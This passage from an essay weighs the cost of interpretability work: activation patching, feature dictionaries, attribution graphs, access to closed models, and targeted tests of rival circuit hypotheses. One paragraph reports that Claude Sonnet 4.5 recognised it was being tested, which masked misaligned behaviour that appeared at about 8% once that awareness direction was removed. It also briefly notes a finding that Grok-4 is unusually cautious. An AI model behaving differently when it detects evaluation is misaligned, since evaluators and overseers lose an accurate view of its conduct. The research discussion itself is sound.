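The result for random letters means "position in a list" is only part of the explanation, and the heads also use something specific to A, B, C and D. The result for numbers is little evidence for or against the explanation, since the model could hardly do the task.

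Lieberum and colleagues also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They describe finding and classifying components by hand as very labour-intensive, and a colleague had to redesign much of their code before it could handle large models. In this study, understanding what the heads did was a bigger obstacle than finding them.

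### Dictionaries and attribution graphs

Feature dictionaries are meant to reduce that labour by giving researchers readable units to start from, but they take a lot of computation to train and are incomplete. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million latents. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic said that finding all of the model's features this way would take vastly more computation than training the model did. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 in the same year. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

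Attribution graphs, the method behind the account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, take a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's March 2025 announcement of that work. The method succeeds about a quarter of the time, so if "a few" means three and failures take as long as successes, each useful account takes about 12 hours. A claim about a mechanism needs evidence from many prompts, which multiplies the work.

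Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of dictionaries and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a tool that turns activations into text. This could save researchers a good deal of reading time, but a plausible description of an activation is still a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the activation.

A researcher who is checking a predicted match may not need a dictionary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and described the results in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team found them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but found that building a dataset for the purpose worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

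### Who can open a frontier model

Patching requires reading and overwriting a model's activations. For closed models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the frontier models of late 2026, only the developers' staff and people they give access to can do this. Even at Google DeepMind, Lieberum and colleagues relied on coworkers to modify the company's systems for their experiments. Outside researchers mostly study models with published weights, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

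Researchers can study a closed model indirectly, but they learn different things than they would from mechanistic analysis. In the companion to its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who ran Grok-4's responses through open models and applied sparse autoencoders to those models' activations. They found that Grok-4 is unusually cautious. This finding is about Grok-4's text, so it can't show which of the model's components produce the caution.

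Published weights are not always enough either. Trott points out that most developers don't release training checkpoints or copies of a model retrained from different random starting weights. Without retrained copies, a researcher who finds a mismatch between a small and a large model can't tell whether it comes from the model's size or from its starting weights. Trott also notes that developers choose which models to release for commercial or research reasons, so the available models aren't a representative sample.

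### Two developers move away from full reverse engineering

The teams with the best access no longer make complete explanations their main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards studying models at other levels of abstraction, and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

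Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed "far out of reach". Its reasons include the familiar problems of superposition, self-repair and persistent dictionary errors. Another reason is that current models reason at length before they answer.

Long reasoning multiplies the number of runs and prevents the researcher from using the gradient shortcut, because the model samples each token and a gradient can't pass through sampling. Google DeepMind suggests measuring a sentence's importance by resampling the rest of the reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. For a chain of 100 sentences, this takes about 10,100 continuations. The researcher learns which sentences matter but not how the model produced them.

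This is limited evidence against comparing mechanisms. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't say that this work should stop. Showing that two models share one circuit also requires much less analysis than fully decomposing either model.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of the pragmatic approach. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in this model, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. They did not need to know the circuit to do this, but the experiment does not show whether a small model that recognises tests does so in the same way. That matters to anyone who wants to study the problem in a small model first.

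Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning internally, their written reasoning will explain less, leaving more for circuit analysis to explain.

### Does automation make small models unnecessary?

AI agents may remove much of the labour. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that agents could already carry out some of its investigations, and it expects them to improve. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead works toward an automated circuit search with provable guarantees. If an agent could analyse each new model from scratch in an afternoon, researchers would seem to have little reason to guess its mechanisms from a smaller one.

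Trott gives two replies to this objection. First, a theory of which mechanisms generalise would explain what makes two models alike, and having one would itself be a sign of scientific progress. Second, automation would produce a huge number of descriptions of individual models, and researchers would need common terms to compare them.

Both replies are reasonable, but they are arguments for the value of a theory, and the practical point largely stands. If analyzing each model were reliable and took little effort, an engineer who wanted to fix one model could ignore all the others.

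The practical case for studying small models is stronger while automated analysis remains unreliable. An agent can test far more hypotheses than a person, so it finds more false ones that pass by luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a small model to make a prediction and registering it before they test the large one. Automation also doesn't help researchers who lack access to the large model. But small models can't help explain abilities they lack, such as Chinchilla's ability to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and automation may be the only practical way to study those.

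### Testing only where the rivals disagree

A researcher with two or three candidate mechanisms can avoid most of the work by skipping every experiment for which the candidates predict the same result. Google DeepMind similarly suggests testing an explanation by what it predicts about an intervention. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals.

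Lieberum and colleagues rejected one mechanism just by looking at attention. The final heads attended to the letters of the options. They would have attended to the text of the options if Chinchilla had copied each letter to the text of its option, found the right text and read the letter there, much as an induction head would. Patching, which the researchers needed to do anyway, still worked between questions of different lengths, whose letters were in different places. This is good evidence against a purely positional mechanism, in which the heads attend to a fixed position in the prompt, such as token 110.

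In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the heads that attend to "John" could steer the name-mover heads or lower the score of "John" directly. Removing these heads would hurt performance in either case, so it can't show which mechanism the model uses. Cutting the link from these heads to the name-movers' queries can distinguish the two.

The closer the two mechanisms' predictions are, the more prompts the test needs. If cutting the link should change the answer on 80% of prompts under one mechanism and 20% under the other, it takes about 8 independent prompts, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. If the predictions are 80% and 75%, it takes about 990. Prompts built from one template aren't independent, so a test in the first case should use more than 8 and vary the wording.

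Two such experiments, each with ten matched-random controls and 100 prompts, would take 2,200 runs. On the earlier assumptions, these runs would need a little over a minute of chip time for a model of Chinchilla's size, not counting the screening for the heads. An outside researcher could also send a developer the prompts, interventions and predicted results, which is a much smaller request than asking for the weights.

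Testing candidate mechanisms saves work only if the true mechanism is among them. The researcher should include one quick test for which all the candidates predict the same result. If the large model gives a different result, none of the candidates is right, and the researcher has to do the full search.
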